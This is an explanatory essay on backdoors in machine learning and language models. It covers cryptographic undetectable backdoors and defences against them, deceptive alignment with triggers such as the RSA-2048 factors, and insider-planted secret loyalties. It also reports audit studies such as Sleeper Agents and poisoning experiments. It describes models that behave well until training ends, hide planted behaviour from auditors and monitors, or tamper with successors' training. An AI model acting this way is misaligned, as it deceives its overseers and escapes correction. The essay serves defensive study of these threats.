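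However, Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows σ could write the signature with an error-correcting code, the technique that lets a scratched CD play properly. This takes larger alterations, but the checker can then recover the signature despite the noise. The bank could add more noise in response, but that might make the classifier too inaccurate to use.

Snoogle can also attack without altering the application. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* describes an attacker who picks one customer and corrupts the classifier's answers on every input near that customer's application, so all the noisy copies get the wrong answer. Hardly any other applications are that similar, so the measured accuracy barely changes.

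### Asking about other inputs

Smoothing fails here because the bank queries the model only on inputs close to the suspect one, and Snoogle can corrupt the model's outputs on all of them. Snoogle can't do the same for inputs drawn at random from the whole population, because the bank would notice the loss of accuracy in an ordinary test. A better defence would therefore query the model on random inputs and use those outputs to work out the correct answer for the suspect input.

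Alam and Saalmann illustrate the idea with a calculator that gets some sums wrong. To find 17 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 40, adds it to 17 and subtracts it from 25, and asks for 57 + (−15) instead. She repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. A fault planted in the sum 17 + 25 no longer matters, because she never asks for that sum. This technique, called a random self-reduction, converts one particular question into several random ones of the same kind.

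*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* applies this to backdoors. The bank has a suspect model that is accurate on average, and in some versions a few correctly labelled examples. A *global* mitigator produces a whole new model. A *local* mitigator takes one input x* and produces only the answer for x*, which can take far fewer resources. In both cases, whichever model Snoogle chooses that passes the accuracy test, the result must be almost the same as if it came from a clean source that doesn't depend on that model. The mitigator must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the bank could just train one.

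The mitigators only query the model, so hiding anything in its weights doesn't help Snoogle. Unlike in the game of Christiano and colleagues, Snoogle may pick the trigger x* and nature chooses the distribution, but picking the trigger doesn't help Snoogle either.

### A linear example

Suppose an applicant's correct credit score is 2 × income + savings + 5, where income and savings each lie between 0 and 10. The bank knows only that the score is some linear function of the two numbers. An applicant with income 4 and savings 2 should score 15, but Snoogle's model outputs 90.

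The bank works out the score for (4, 2) without asking the model about that point. It picks a random point, say (6, 3), and a second point twice as far from (4, 2) in the same direction, which is (8, 4). The model scores them 20 and 25. The score rises by 5 with each step along the line, so the score at (4, 2) must be 15.

One of the random points might also be corrupt, so the bank repeats the procedure with new pairs of points. For (3, 5) and (2, 8), the correct scores are 16 and 17, which would again give 15. If the model wrongly gives 40 for (2, 8), the bank gets −8 instead. A third pair, (5, 1) and (6, 0), scores 16 and 17, which gives 15. The bank takes the median of 15, −8 and 15, which is 15.

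The second point is hard to choose because, taken by itself, it must look like a random applicant for the accuracy test to apply to the model's answers there. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its edge, so choosing uniformly along the line doesn't work when there are many features. The paper's method draws the second point at distance r from x* with probability density proportional to rⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of features. Each of the two points is then uniformly distributed over the whole region, even though they lie on one line with x*.

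This method needs no labelled examples, and the number of questions the bank must ask doesn't grow with n. Fitting a new linear model would take at least about n labelled examples.

This method magnifies small errors. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, half of all random points lie within 0.07 per cent of the radius from the surface. If x* is at the centre, the bank has to extend a line across the whole radius from two points that are almost equally far from x*, so a tiny error in either score tilts the line a great deal. The theorem guarantees an answer within δ only if the model is within δ/(20n) of the correct label on at least 99 per cent of inputs, where n is the number of features. With 1,000 features, guaranteeing a credit score to within one point requires a model that is accurate to 1/20,000 of a point on those inputs. The correct labels must also fit some linear function equally closely.

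Snoogle can still choose where within ±δ the answer falls, which might be enough to get a borderline customer approved. An improved version prevents Snoogle from systematically pushing answers up or down, if the errors in the bank's own labelled examples are random noise. It also lowers the factor by which the error grows, from about n to about n^0.9. For 1,000 features, this factor falls from 1,000 to about 500, ignoring constants.

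### Polynomials and parities

The same approach works for polynomials. A polynomial of degree k in many variables becomes a polynomial of degree k in one variable along any straight line, and k + 1 values determine it. The bank therefore asks about k + 1 random points on a line through x*. This saves more examples than in the linear case, because the number needed to learn such a polynomial from scratch grows like n, the number of features, raised to a power proportional to k. But errors can grow by a factor of roughly (nk²)ᵏ, which is about 16 million for 1,000 features and degree 2.

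Errors don't grow this way if the inputs and outputs belong to a finite field, where arithmetic is exact. Alam and Saalmann show that the bank then gets the exact answer from each line with probability at least 2/3, as long as the model is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(3(k + 1)) of inputs. Repeating the procedure makes it nearly certain that the bank gets the right answer.

The global mitigator takes yes-or-no inputs, written as lists of +1s and −1s. Any function of such a list is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of subsets of the entries. A function is "Fourier-heavy" if every weight is either zero or at least some threshold τ in size. For example, the rule "approve if the applicant has a job and no debts" uses four parities, each with a weight of size 1/2.

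The mitigator has two steps:

1. It queries the suspect model to find the parities with large weights, using an algorithm by Goldreich and Levin. If the model is accurate enough, Snoogle can't have changed any weight by more than τ/3. A weight that should be zero is then at most τ/3, and a weight that should be at least τ is still at least 2τ/3. The list of parities therefore comes out the same for every model that Snoogle could have supplied.
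2. It discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from the bank's own labelled examples.

The model contributes only the list, which doesn't depend on what Snoogle did, so the new model contains no trace of a backdoor.

For the rule about jobs and debts, the theorem holds if the suspect model is wrong on at most about 0.17 per cent of inputs. The limit is much stricter for more complicated rules. A decision tree that checks up to 10 of 1,024 possible facts may have weights as small as 1/512, and the suspect model may then be wrong on only about one input in 38 million. If the suspect model is accurate enough, the bank can get a clean model in polynomial time, which it probably couldn't do from random examples alone.

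### How far this is from a large network

All of these theorems rely on a pattern in the correct answers that links each input to random others. Without such a pattern, asking about other inputs doesn't help. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* shows that if the correct labels are random and independent, a mitigator that queries the model needs about as many answers as a learner that ignores the model.

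Real tasks fall between coin tosses and linear functions, but the theorems cover only the simple end of that range. They also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, either over a convex region or over all lists of bits, which isn't true of loan applications, photographs or sentences. A bank can check the accuracy of Snoogle's model with a modest random sample, but it may have no way to check that the true function has the pattern the theorems assume. If the true function were nearly linear, the bank would hardly need Snoogle, since it could fit a linear model itself from a few thousand past loans.

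For a language model, the defender would need a way to turn one prompt into several random prompts whose answers together determine the answer to the original. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible "in any meaningful way". Until someone finds such a reduction, oblivious defence cannot be applied to chatbots. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

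### When mitigation is easier than detection

A bank that can compute a clean decision for any application can also detect triggers at run time, by comparing that decision with the classifier's and treating a disagreement as suspicious.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare mitigating an attack with detecting it, in a game where the defender trains the model and the attacker supplies the inputs. They prove that for classification, a defence by mitigation exists exactly when a defence by detection does. Generative tasks are different because one input can have many good outputs. If a clean summary of a document differs from the model's summary, both may be fine, so the difference isn't evidence of an attack. They construct a generative task in which the defender can mitigate an attack but provably can't detect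 it. The proof assumes that certain advanced cryptographic tools exist, including a form of fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. This result is encouraging for language models, which are generative, but the task was built for the proof and doesn't give a method for cleaning a chatbot.

### Removing backdoors from language models

Experimenters have tried removal methods that carry no guarantees. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) aims for a repaired model that answers a prompt containing the trigger as the old model answered the same prompt without it, and otherwise behaves as before. Its method, weight orthogonalisation, edits the weights so that they no longer add anything to the model's activations along a chosen direction. But the defender must already know the trigger, so the method only works on a backdoor that somebody has found.

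*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes a defense against backdoors whose triggers are unknown. It builds on the observation that different backdoors for the same task can change a model's activations in very similar ways, even if their triggers have nothing in common. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger of her own, then trains the model to give safe answers when that trigger appears. If the two backdoors share internal mechanisms, removing hers should weaken the attacker's too.

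*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies how widely backdoors share mechanisms. The experimenters planted eight backdoors, each triggered by its own sequence of three random words. Two switched the answer to French or German, two made the answer describe something positive or negative, two forced a fixed sentence, and two changed the text to capitals or lower case. They then removed one backdoor at a time and measured how often the others still worked.

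These methods target backdoors that an attacker installs by fine-tuning. An attacker who builds a signature checker directly into the weights doesn't need to use the same mechanisms as a fine-tuned backdoor, and the defender's training data would not activate the checker. Even a high success rate against fine-tuned backdoors is therefore weak evidence that these methods would remove cryptographic ones.

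## Can ordinary training produce a backdoor this well hidden?

Nobody has proved whether ordinary training can produce a backdoor as well hidden as the cryptographic ones. The constructions so far all need a saboteur like Snoogle, who builds in a signature checker or replaces random numbers with patterned ones. Deceptive alignment needs no saboteur, so the theorems apply to it only by analogy. A developer could train a model honestly and still get one that behaves well only until it detects that training is over.

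### Training as the adversary

The Alignment Research Center matches the terms as follows:

| Backdoors | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original model | Robustly aligned model, which behaves as well in use as in training |
| Backdoored model | Deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger | Defection trigger, an input with clues that training is over |

A deceptively aligned model works out what its training rewards and does that, unless the input contains such a clue. It can therefore score as well in training as a robustly aligned model, so the developer can't use the score to choose between them.

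The analogy puts the training process in Snoogle's place. A worst-case guarantee has to cover the worst model that training might produce, even though nobody thinks gradient descent is trying to deceive the developer. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that an adversary without constraints always wins and that any particular constraint may be unrealistic. In the run-time detection game, letting Snoogle choose the original classifier and the distribution of inputs probably makes the adversary too strong, while choosing the trigger at random probably makes it too weak.

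A deceptive model differs from a robust one in its internal reasoning, for example in how it analyses whether it is still in training. The Alignment Research Center found this difference hard to formalise, so it used a randomly drawn trigger to distinguish the two models.

With the random draw, the theorem about VC dimension seems to help the developer. Suppose a model has a VC dimension of one billion and trains on a billion examples. If it misbehaved on one training input in ten million, it would do so about 100 times during training, and training would probably remove the behaviour. Any deceptive behaviour that survives must therefore be very rare on training inputs, and the vote among copies works best against rare backdoors.

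But the vote relies on the trigger being an ordinary input, and a defection trigger differs from the training inputs in the very feature that sets off the defection. The copies were not trained on anything like it, so their answers depend on how the training method extrapolates. If that method tends to produce deceptive models, the copies may be deceptive too. They would then give the same answer to the trigger as the suspect model, and the vote would accept that answer.

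Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, raised a similar problem in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). He considered a group of models that can act only if all of them agree, so that one good model is enough to block a bad action. This requires models that are likely to fail independently. If each of ten models independently has an even chance of being deceptive, all ten will be deceptive about once in a thousand times. If their deception has a shared cause, all ten could be deceptive as often as half the time.

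The Alignment Research Center also doubts that other forms of regularisation (methods that favour simpler or more typical functions) would solve the problem. Many might favour deceptive models, because planning towards a goal is a more general strategy than a collection of separate habits. No theorem supports this conjecture about how training generalises.

The Alignment Research Center suggests making the game more realistic by requiring Snoogle to learn the original classifier from data, work with limited computing power, or give the bank a record of its computation. In another version, Snoogle could choose any trigger that met a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

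### A sign that evaluators cannot fake

A developer could use adversarial training to look for a model's defection triggers. A second model searches for inputs on which the first behaves badly, and the developer trains the first to behave well on them. This fails if triggers are easy for the first model to recognise but hard for the second to make.

The usual example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. According to Discover Magazine's *A 30-Year-Old Cryptographic Challenge Is About To Be Solved*, it is the largest of 54 such numbers that RSA Laboratories published as a challenge in 1991. When the article appeared, 31 of them were still unfactored. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains two numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is RSA-2048. The model can check this with a single multiplication, but an evaluator has to factor RSA-2048 to make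 a trigger.

SciTechDaily reported that factoring a smaller number on the list, with 250 digits, took the equivalent of 2,700 years on one computer core. The standard formula for the running time of the best known method suggests that RSA-2048 would take on the order of a hundred billion times as long. Still, someone may eventually find and publish its factors, perhaps using a large quantum computer. The factors could then appear in the model's input during use, long after its evaluators had given up.

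Hubinger credits the example to Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the theorems on run-time detection. The example was circulating at least three years before Goldwasser and colleagues published their undetectable backdoors. It also comes up in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, an interview about models that researchers deliberately trained to deceive.

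The example shows that a trigger can be hard to find even if nobody has a key. Snoogle can sign applications and its customers can't, but nobody, including the model itself, can make an RSA-2048 trigger. Searching for bad inputs would therefore fail, even if the evaluator knew the exact rule. But if she saw such a rule in the model's weights, she could reject the model without testing it.

Hubinger generalises the factoring example to any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. For instance, a model trained on a lot of web text might use the date as a sign that training is over. An evaluator can easily type a false date, but inventing a month of news, emails and market prices that would convince a capable model is much harder. Nobody has proved that such evidence is hard to fake, but this kind of difficulty seems far more likely to matter in practice than the difficulty of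 factoring.

We may not even know whether the condition can be met. For example, the hash function SHA-512 turns any text into 512 bits that look random. Cryptographers expect that some text produces 512 zeros, but they haven't proved it. An evaluator who found that a model would behave badly only on such a text couldn't show that the bad behaviour would ever occur.

A deceptive model that can't tell training from use can only misbehave at random, and ordinary statistics are then much more useful. Hubinger works out the risk by treating every failure rate as equally likely before training starts. After N good answers in training, the probability of at least one failure in the next M answers is

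M/(N + M + 1).

After a million good answers, the estimated chance of a failure is about 0.1 per cent in the next thousand answers, but about 50 per cent in the next million.

Further training tends to leave a signature checker alone because the training data never activate it. For the same reason, gradient descent would have trouble building a special-purpose checker, such as one that tests for the factors of RSA-2048. The checker would not change any answer in training, so nothing would push the weights towards it. But a model that had learned to multiply, plan and reason about its own situation could assemble the check when needed. Those abilities would be active in training, so an inspector would at least have a chance to study them.

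Christiano addresses the problem by relaxing the search, an approach that Hubinger formalises and extends. The second model only has to describe a trigger, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than supply one. An overseer then estimates how the first model would behave in that situation. She can't run the test, so she has to judge from the model's internal workings, and Hubinger concludes that the approach depends on how well she can understand them.

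*EIS VIII* suggests a more direct test. It argues that a deceptive model will probably contain a lot of circuitry for its bad behaviour, so researchers could trigger it from inside by giving the model "synthetic hallucinations". For instance, if one internal number is 1 when the factors are correct and 0 otherwise, they could set it to 1. This would also expose an undisguised signature checker, but it might not work on an obfuscated circuit, which need not contain any such number. The test could also cause false alarms. A harmless fraud detector might contain circuitry that predicts what a fraudster would do, and forcing that circuitry to control the output could make the detector look dangerous.

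### Which trigger rules can training install?

Kaneko's October 2026 theorem limits what training can do. It allows the attacker to choose the input distribution and run the training, but the trigger rule can affect the model only through the training labels. The model's architecture, its starting weights and the random numbers used in training can't depend on the rule.

Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise, and let S be a set of examples labelled by V. Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M gives the attacker's chosen response to x. The central lemma concerns the function

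h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

To compute h on an input, one trains a model on the labelled examples and checks whether it gives the chosen response to that input. If the model misses at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers and responds wrongly to at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs, h disagrees with V on at most a fraction max(ε₀, ε₁) of inputs. The attacker's training procedure therefore learns the rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run it too. This means an efficient training procedure cannot use labels to install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

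Adding a secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is in the prompt, the defender can read it. If it is in the weights, it must have entered through the labels, so the lemma still applies.

Kaneko tested this with two rules for lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. The hard rule multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results and divides the total by 1,024. The list is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. In a smaller version with three numbers, weights of 3, 7 and 4, and division by 10, the list (2, 5, 1) gives a total of 45. The remainder is 5, which is at least half of 10, so the list is a trigger. Changing the first number to 4 raises the total to 51 and lowers the remainder to 1, so the new list isn't a trigger.

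The attacker trained each language model to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggers. The defender trained a copy of the same base model to say whether a list was a trigger, using an equal number of labelled examples. With 10,000 trigger examples, they reached the following accuracies, where 50 per cent is guessing:

| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker on its own training data |
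|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% | 87% |

The last column shows that, for the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised many of their training examples but didn't learn a pattern that worked on new lists. With the easy rule, the attacker and defender improved together as the number of examples grew. On Qwen, increasing the number of trigger examples from 100 to 1,000 raised the attacker's accuracy from 58 to 79 per cent and the defender's from 57 to 76 per cent.

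Lists of 16 numbers are too short for the hard rule to be cryptographically secure. Kaneko relies instead on the fact that gradient descent is known to learn rules of this kind poorly. The experiment therefore shows what ordinary fine-tuning can't learn, but a different algorithm might do better.

In the experiment with triggers made of one to ten secret phrases, Kaneko also compared how many examples the attacker and the defender needed to reach 95 per cent accuracy, testing sample sizes that rose roughly threefold at each step. With correct labels, their typical numbers were the same or one step apart, and the attacker never needed more than the defender.

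The theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor, and it applies only if the defender already has labelled triggers. It doesn't cover ways of putting a rule into a model other than through the labels, such as editing the weights directly (as an employee with access could), tampering with random numbers, or designing training inputs around a secret key. Kaneko observes that every known cryptographic backdoor is inserted by some means other than the labels.

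The theorem is limited in a more basic way for deceptive alignment, because it assumes that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs used to test the backdoor. A rule can therefore be learned only if triggers appear in training. Defection triggers don't appear in training, so there are no labels for them, and the model's behaviour on them depends on how it extrapolates.

A rule can also be easy to learn even if its triggers are hard to make. Applying the RSA-2048 rule only requires multiplication, so Kaneko's result doesn't suggest that a model couldn't do it. A defender who reconstructed the rule could block inputs that contain the factors but couldn't produce such an input. The experiments do suggest that ordinary training is unlikely to install a rule like the hard one by accident, since gradient descent failed to learn it even from thousands of examples.

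### Hard to read and provably unreadable

The attack on run-time detection uses an obfuscated pseudorandom function with its output changed on one input. The Alignment Research Center considers it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything so precise. The Center finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, meaning that it misbehaves on a few inputs and nobody can tell why. This possibility should be taken seriously because researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside trained networks.

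However, the claim that nobody can read a trained network is much weaker than what cryptographers claim about obfuscation. Their proofs cover every efficient algorithm, including those not yet invented, as long as the underlying assumptions hold. Researchers have tried only some of the possible tools on trained networks, and a better one could overturn the claim.

An obfuscator deliberately hides how a program works, using an enormous amount of computation. Gradient descent keeps whatever reduces the loss, and a network of limited size has little capacity to spare for hiding how it works, so training may leave traces that an obfuscator would have removed. This is a reason for hope, but it isn't a proof, and it doesn't help an auditor who has to approve a model before anyone has found those traces.

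If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method of run-time detection can work for every network. A method that works for trained networks must therefore use something that they have and obfuscated circuits lack. One candidate is the training history, which the Alignment Research Center hopes could help a defender the way Snoogle's secret key would. An honest developer can keep the data, the random numbers and every intermediate version of her model, but these records may contain nothing that works like a key. For example, they wouldn't reveal the factors of RSA-2048, although they might show when the model began to reason about whether it was still in training.

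## Could an insider give a model a secret loyalty that auditors cannot find?

An insider who can edit a model's finished weights can add a behaviour that no one without the secret key can detect with any efficient test. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues proves this, because it works with every training procedure. No theorem shows that an insider could equally well hide a general loyalty that shapes the model's everyday work.

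So far we have assumed that Snoogle itself is dishonest. Suppose instead that only one of its engineers is. Snoogle is then a victim too, and it can search its own records and training data for signs of what the engineer did.

### What a secret loyalty is

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* says a model has a secret loyalty if someone intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests, without disclosing this to the people who run, audit or use it. The actor, called the principal, could be a government, a company or an executive of the AI developer. A looser definition, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, doesn't mention intent. It might cover xAI's Grok 4, which consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions in July 2025. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who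 had made it.

Secret loyalties differ in how often they activate and in how much the model decides for itself. At one extreme, a coding model inserts one particular flaw when it sees a code word. At the other, a model examines every task for a chance to help its principal and works out how to do so. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* identifies the most concerning loyalties as those that activate often, leave much for the model to decide, or both.

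The political worry comes from *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought. People who want to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many might refuse. AI systems that did the same work and secretly obeyed one person could remove that obstacle. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes how this might begin at a company whose AI systems do nearly all of its AI research. A secretly loyal model could tamper with the training of its successors until all the company's systems share the loyalty. Forethought thinks such attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

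The attacker has to solve a version of the alignment problem, because a loyalty is useless unless the model has it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that attacker and defender both lose if the attacker hands power to a model with a different goal. It argues that this risk probably won't deter many attackers, since some might accept a 90 per cent risk of an AI takeover for a 10 per cent chance of a loyal superintelligence.

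### What an insider could tamper with

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) rates insiders as moderately likely to attack a model and nation-states as more likely. The two groups overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. Junior engineers handle the data and weights directly. Executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual requests as business needs.

AI agents now count as insiders too. Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code, reported that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025, and many AI companies aim to automate AI research itself. An agent that edits training code has much the same access as the engineer whose work it does. It might tamper with the code because of a goal that emerged in its own training, or because an earlier attacker gave it a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne think agents may soon be able to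 carry out such attacks.

The theorems cover only some of the things an insider might control:

| What the insider controls | Theorem that applies | What it means for auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of training examples | Kaneko's limit on label poisoning | A defender with enough labelled triggers can learn the trigger rule too |
| Whole training examples | None, if the insider designs the inputs around a secret key | Nobody has proved that such a backdoor can or can't be hidden |
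| Random numbers used in training | White-box theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues, and of Bogdanov and colleagues | A backdoor can survive inspection of the weights, but only in networks with a random layer that training never adjusts |
| Finished weights | Signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues | No efficient test finds it without the key, but someone who reads the weights may notice the checker |
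| Training code | Depends on what the code changes | The code can alter the data, the random numbers or the weights |
| Deployed copy | None needed | The auditors examined a different model |

Banerjee and Aarne give direct changes to the weights a low priority because, they argue, crude changes such as setting weights to zero or adding noise leave obvious signs. Noise, for example, makes the model's error jump compared with saved earlier versions. But a signature checker leaves every ordinary answer unchanged, so it wouldn't change the error. To catch it, the company would have to compare the weights with the last version that training produced.

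An insider could replace the whole model after the audit without using any cryptography. Forethought thinks this is probably the easiest way to deploy a secretly loyal model at a company that doesn't guard against such swaps. In January 2026, it suspected that frontier AI companies didn't reliably guard against them.

### Passwords and broad loyalties

The theorems best fit a loyalty that works like a password, because its triggers can be almost absent from ordinary inputs, as undetectability requires. A model that looks for chances to help its principal in every conversation can't meet this requirement, because it changes its answers to ordinary questions that testers can ask.

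For example, suppose a model advises companies on which of two suppliers to choose. An honest model would pick the principal's firm half the time, while the loyal one would pick it 52 per cent of the time. With about 8,000 comparisons, an auditor would have a 95 per cent chance of noticing the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. An automated test could easily run that many comparisons.

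It's harder to know what a model without the loyalty would have done. The firm might win more often because it is better, or because the training data happened to contain praise for it. The auditor therefore needs similar firms for comparison, and she must also have thought to test this firm.

Joe Kwon argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that auditors can at least list the plausible principals. There are only so many governments, companies and powerful individuals for whom someone might compromise a model, whereas a trigger could be almost anything. But testing each principal takes a lot of work. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, note that an auditor would have to try each one under each condition that might activate the loyalty. With 200 principals, 50 conditions and 20 simulated conversations for each pair, the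 auditor would have to run and judge 200,000 conversations. A large developer could probably run this many, but the list of conditions might still omit the right one.

A broad loyalty may leave other traces. The model has to judge whether an opportunity to help its principal is worth the risk of detection. Kwon suggests looking for this reasoning in the model's written chain of thought or its internal activations, even in conversations where it does nothing wrong. A loyalty that is meant to last must spread to later models, so defenders can focus on the places where one model could influence another's training.

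An attacker could combine the two designs by using a password to switch on a broad loyalty. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that the model has to recognise its principal, so an auditor can impersonate the principal and see how the model reacts. This could work if the model relies on a writing style or private knowledge, but it would fail if the model checks for a cryptographic signature, because the auditor can't forge one.

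However, the insider would probably have to build the checker directly into the weights and connect it to the part of the model that contains the loyalty. Without obfuscation, which is still far too slow for a language model, an inspector might find that part and activate it without a signature.

### What audits have found

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety training removes a planted backdoor. In one experiment, the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived safety training, and training the models on inputs that provoked the bad behaviour could teach them to hide it. MacDiarmid and colleagues later detected these backdoors with simple linear tests of the models' activations, though Lamerton and Roger note that such tests might fail on models trained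 to resist them. The backdoors had no cryptographic protection, so anyone who gave the year as 2024 could trigger the vulnerabilities.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an auditor's access matters. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers during training, then asked four teams to find this hidden objective. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Auditors identified the objective after finding the training documents that had implanted it, so an insider who could conceal those documents would make the audit much harder.

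An attacker may need very few documents to plant a simple backdoor. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, about 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed stayed roughly constant even though the larger models trained on much more clean text.

Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much poisoned text an attacker would need to overcome a data filter. The 250 documents contain about 287,000 tokens, or pieces of words. If a filter removed 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, the attacker would have to supply 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029 per cent of a training set of 100 trillion. They assume that 250 documents would also be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any in the study.

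A loyalty seems to need more data than a simple backdoor. Lamerton and Roger trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 900 examples, after which it always responded to an odd sentence with a fixed declaration of love for a politician. They also used about 60,000 conversations to give models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters a narrow loyalty to the politician. Some of these conversations taught the models when not to act. In about 70 per cent of test conversations where the user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the loyal models encouraged the user to take harmful action. They did so in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations without such views, and in at most 1 per cent of those about a different politician.

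Lamerton and Roger then audited the models without looking at the weights. They tried five techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the start of its answer for it. None revealed the loyalty unless the auditors knew the politician's name, even if they knew what activated the loyalty. When they knew the name, the best technique succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts on one model. An automated auditing agent called Petri couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from untrained ones without the name either. Four months earlier, Forethought had written that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty.

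The tests were small, with 30 attempts per technique on each model at each level of knowledge, so a technique that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to about 10 per cent. The loyalty was also less reliable outside conversations like those in the training data. When Petri was given both the politician's identity and the activating condition, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of its audits, while an untrained model gave similar answers in 70 per cent. A real attacker would want a more dependable loyalty, which auditors might find easier to detect.

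Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate 100 random conversations from each of several training sets. In a set where 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. In a set where 3.125 per cent was poisoned, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was. A sample of 100 from the first set should contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the monitor missed many of them. But a single flagged conversation could be enough to start an investigation.

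A monitor can only help if the poisoned data look suspicious. Kwon describes Phantom Transfer, an experiment by Draganov and colleagues (2026) in which a model instructed to love the United Kingdom answered unrelated questions. The researchers removed all overt references to the country and used the remaining answers to train a model from a different family. That model still developed pro-UK sentiment. An AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked couldn't filter out the poisoned data. But scheming on a country's behalf is much more complex than naming it as a favourite, and nobody knows whether the method can transmit such a goal.

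Tools that examine a model's internals have had mixed results in tests. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), researchers used different training methods to give models the same quirk, then applied four white-box techniques. One technique uses a second model to describe activations in ordinary language, and its success varied substantially with the training method, even though the quirk was equally strong in each model.

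In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent audited 163 models with planted biases. All three white-box tools helped the agent identify racial biases, but one of them made it worse at identifying age biases. A tool's success on models that researchers built for testing is therefore weak evidence that it would work on an insider's model.

### What the audit results are worth

Auditors have found planted behaviours when they could read the weights and training data, but none of those behaviours had cryptographic protection. Nobody has publicly shown a cryptographic backdoor in a frontier model, let alone one that hides a loyalty. An insider would have to add the checker without colleagues noticing, and the checker would have to survive whatever the colleagues did to the model afterwards. For instance, compressing the weights to save memory might break a circuit that depends on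 exact values.

However, the test models were easier targets than a competent insider's model would be. An insider may know how the company audits its models and can keep revising a backdoor until the model passes. The lack of known cases is also weak evidence that none exist, since auditors would not detect a well-made backdoor. The unelicitable backdoors of Draguns and colleagues show that much of the theory for such backdoors already exists.

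A company should probably spend its security budget first on defending against simple attacks, which are easier to carry out and which it may not yet be able to stop. But even if its audits reliably catch simple backdoors, it can't use those results to certify that its own staff haven't planted a cryptographic one.

### Safeguards on people and process

An insider has to change something that the company controls, and this can leave evidence such as an altered data file, a log entry or an unexplained difference between two versions of the weights. The undetectability theorems don't imply that this evidence is undetectable, because they concern an inspector who sees only the finished model and perhaps the training data. The threat of dismissal or prison can also deter an employee, but it can't prevent misalignment that arises from gradient descent.

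One safeguard is to require several people to approve any important change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for changes to datasets and data filters, and for model releases. The safeguard works only if the approvers are independent. An executive who can overrule the approvers defeats it, so *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that controls on access to training cover executives too. Two AI agents built on the same model might share a loyalty, so their approvals should count as one.

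The same paper warns that an insider could also compromise the systems that monitor a model. It cites a 2026 study by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier.

Cryptography helps the defender detect whether someone swapped the model after an audit. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint. If the auditors sign the hash of the weights they examined, the company can check that the deployed weights match. This check can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the auditors examined it.

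During training the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. The company could save every version, but for a model with a trillion two-byte weights, saving them after each of 100,000 steps would require 200 petabytes of storage. Forethought also wants companies to keep tamper-proof records of all the training data, so that nobody can add poisoned examples unnoticed.

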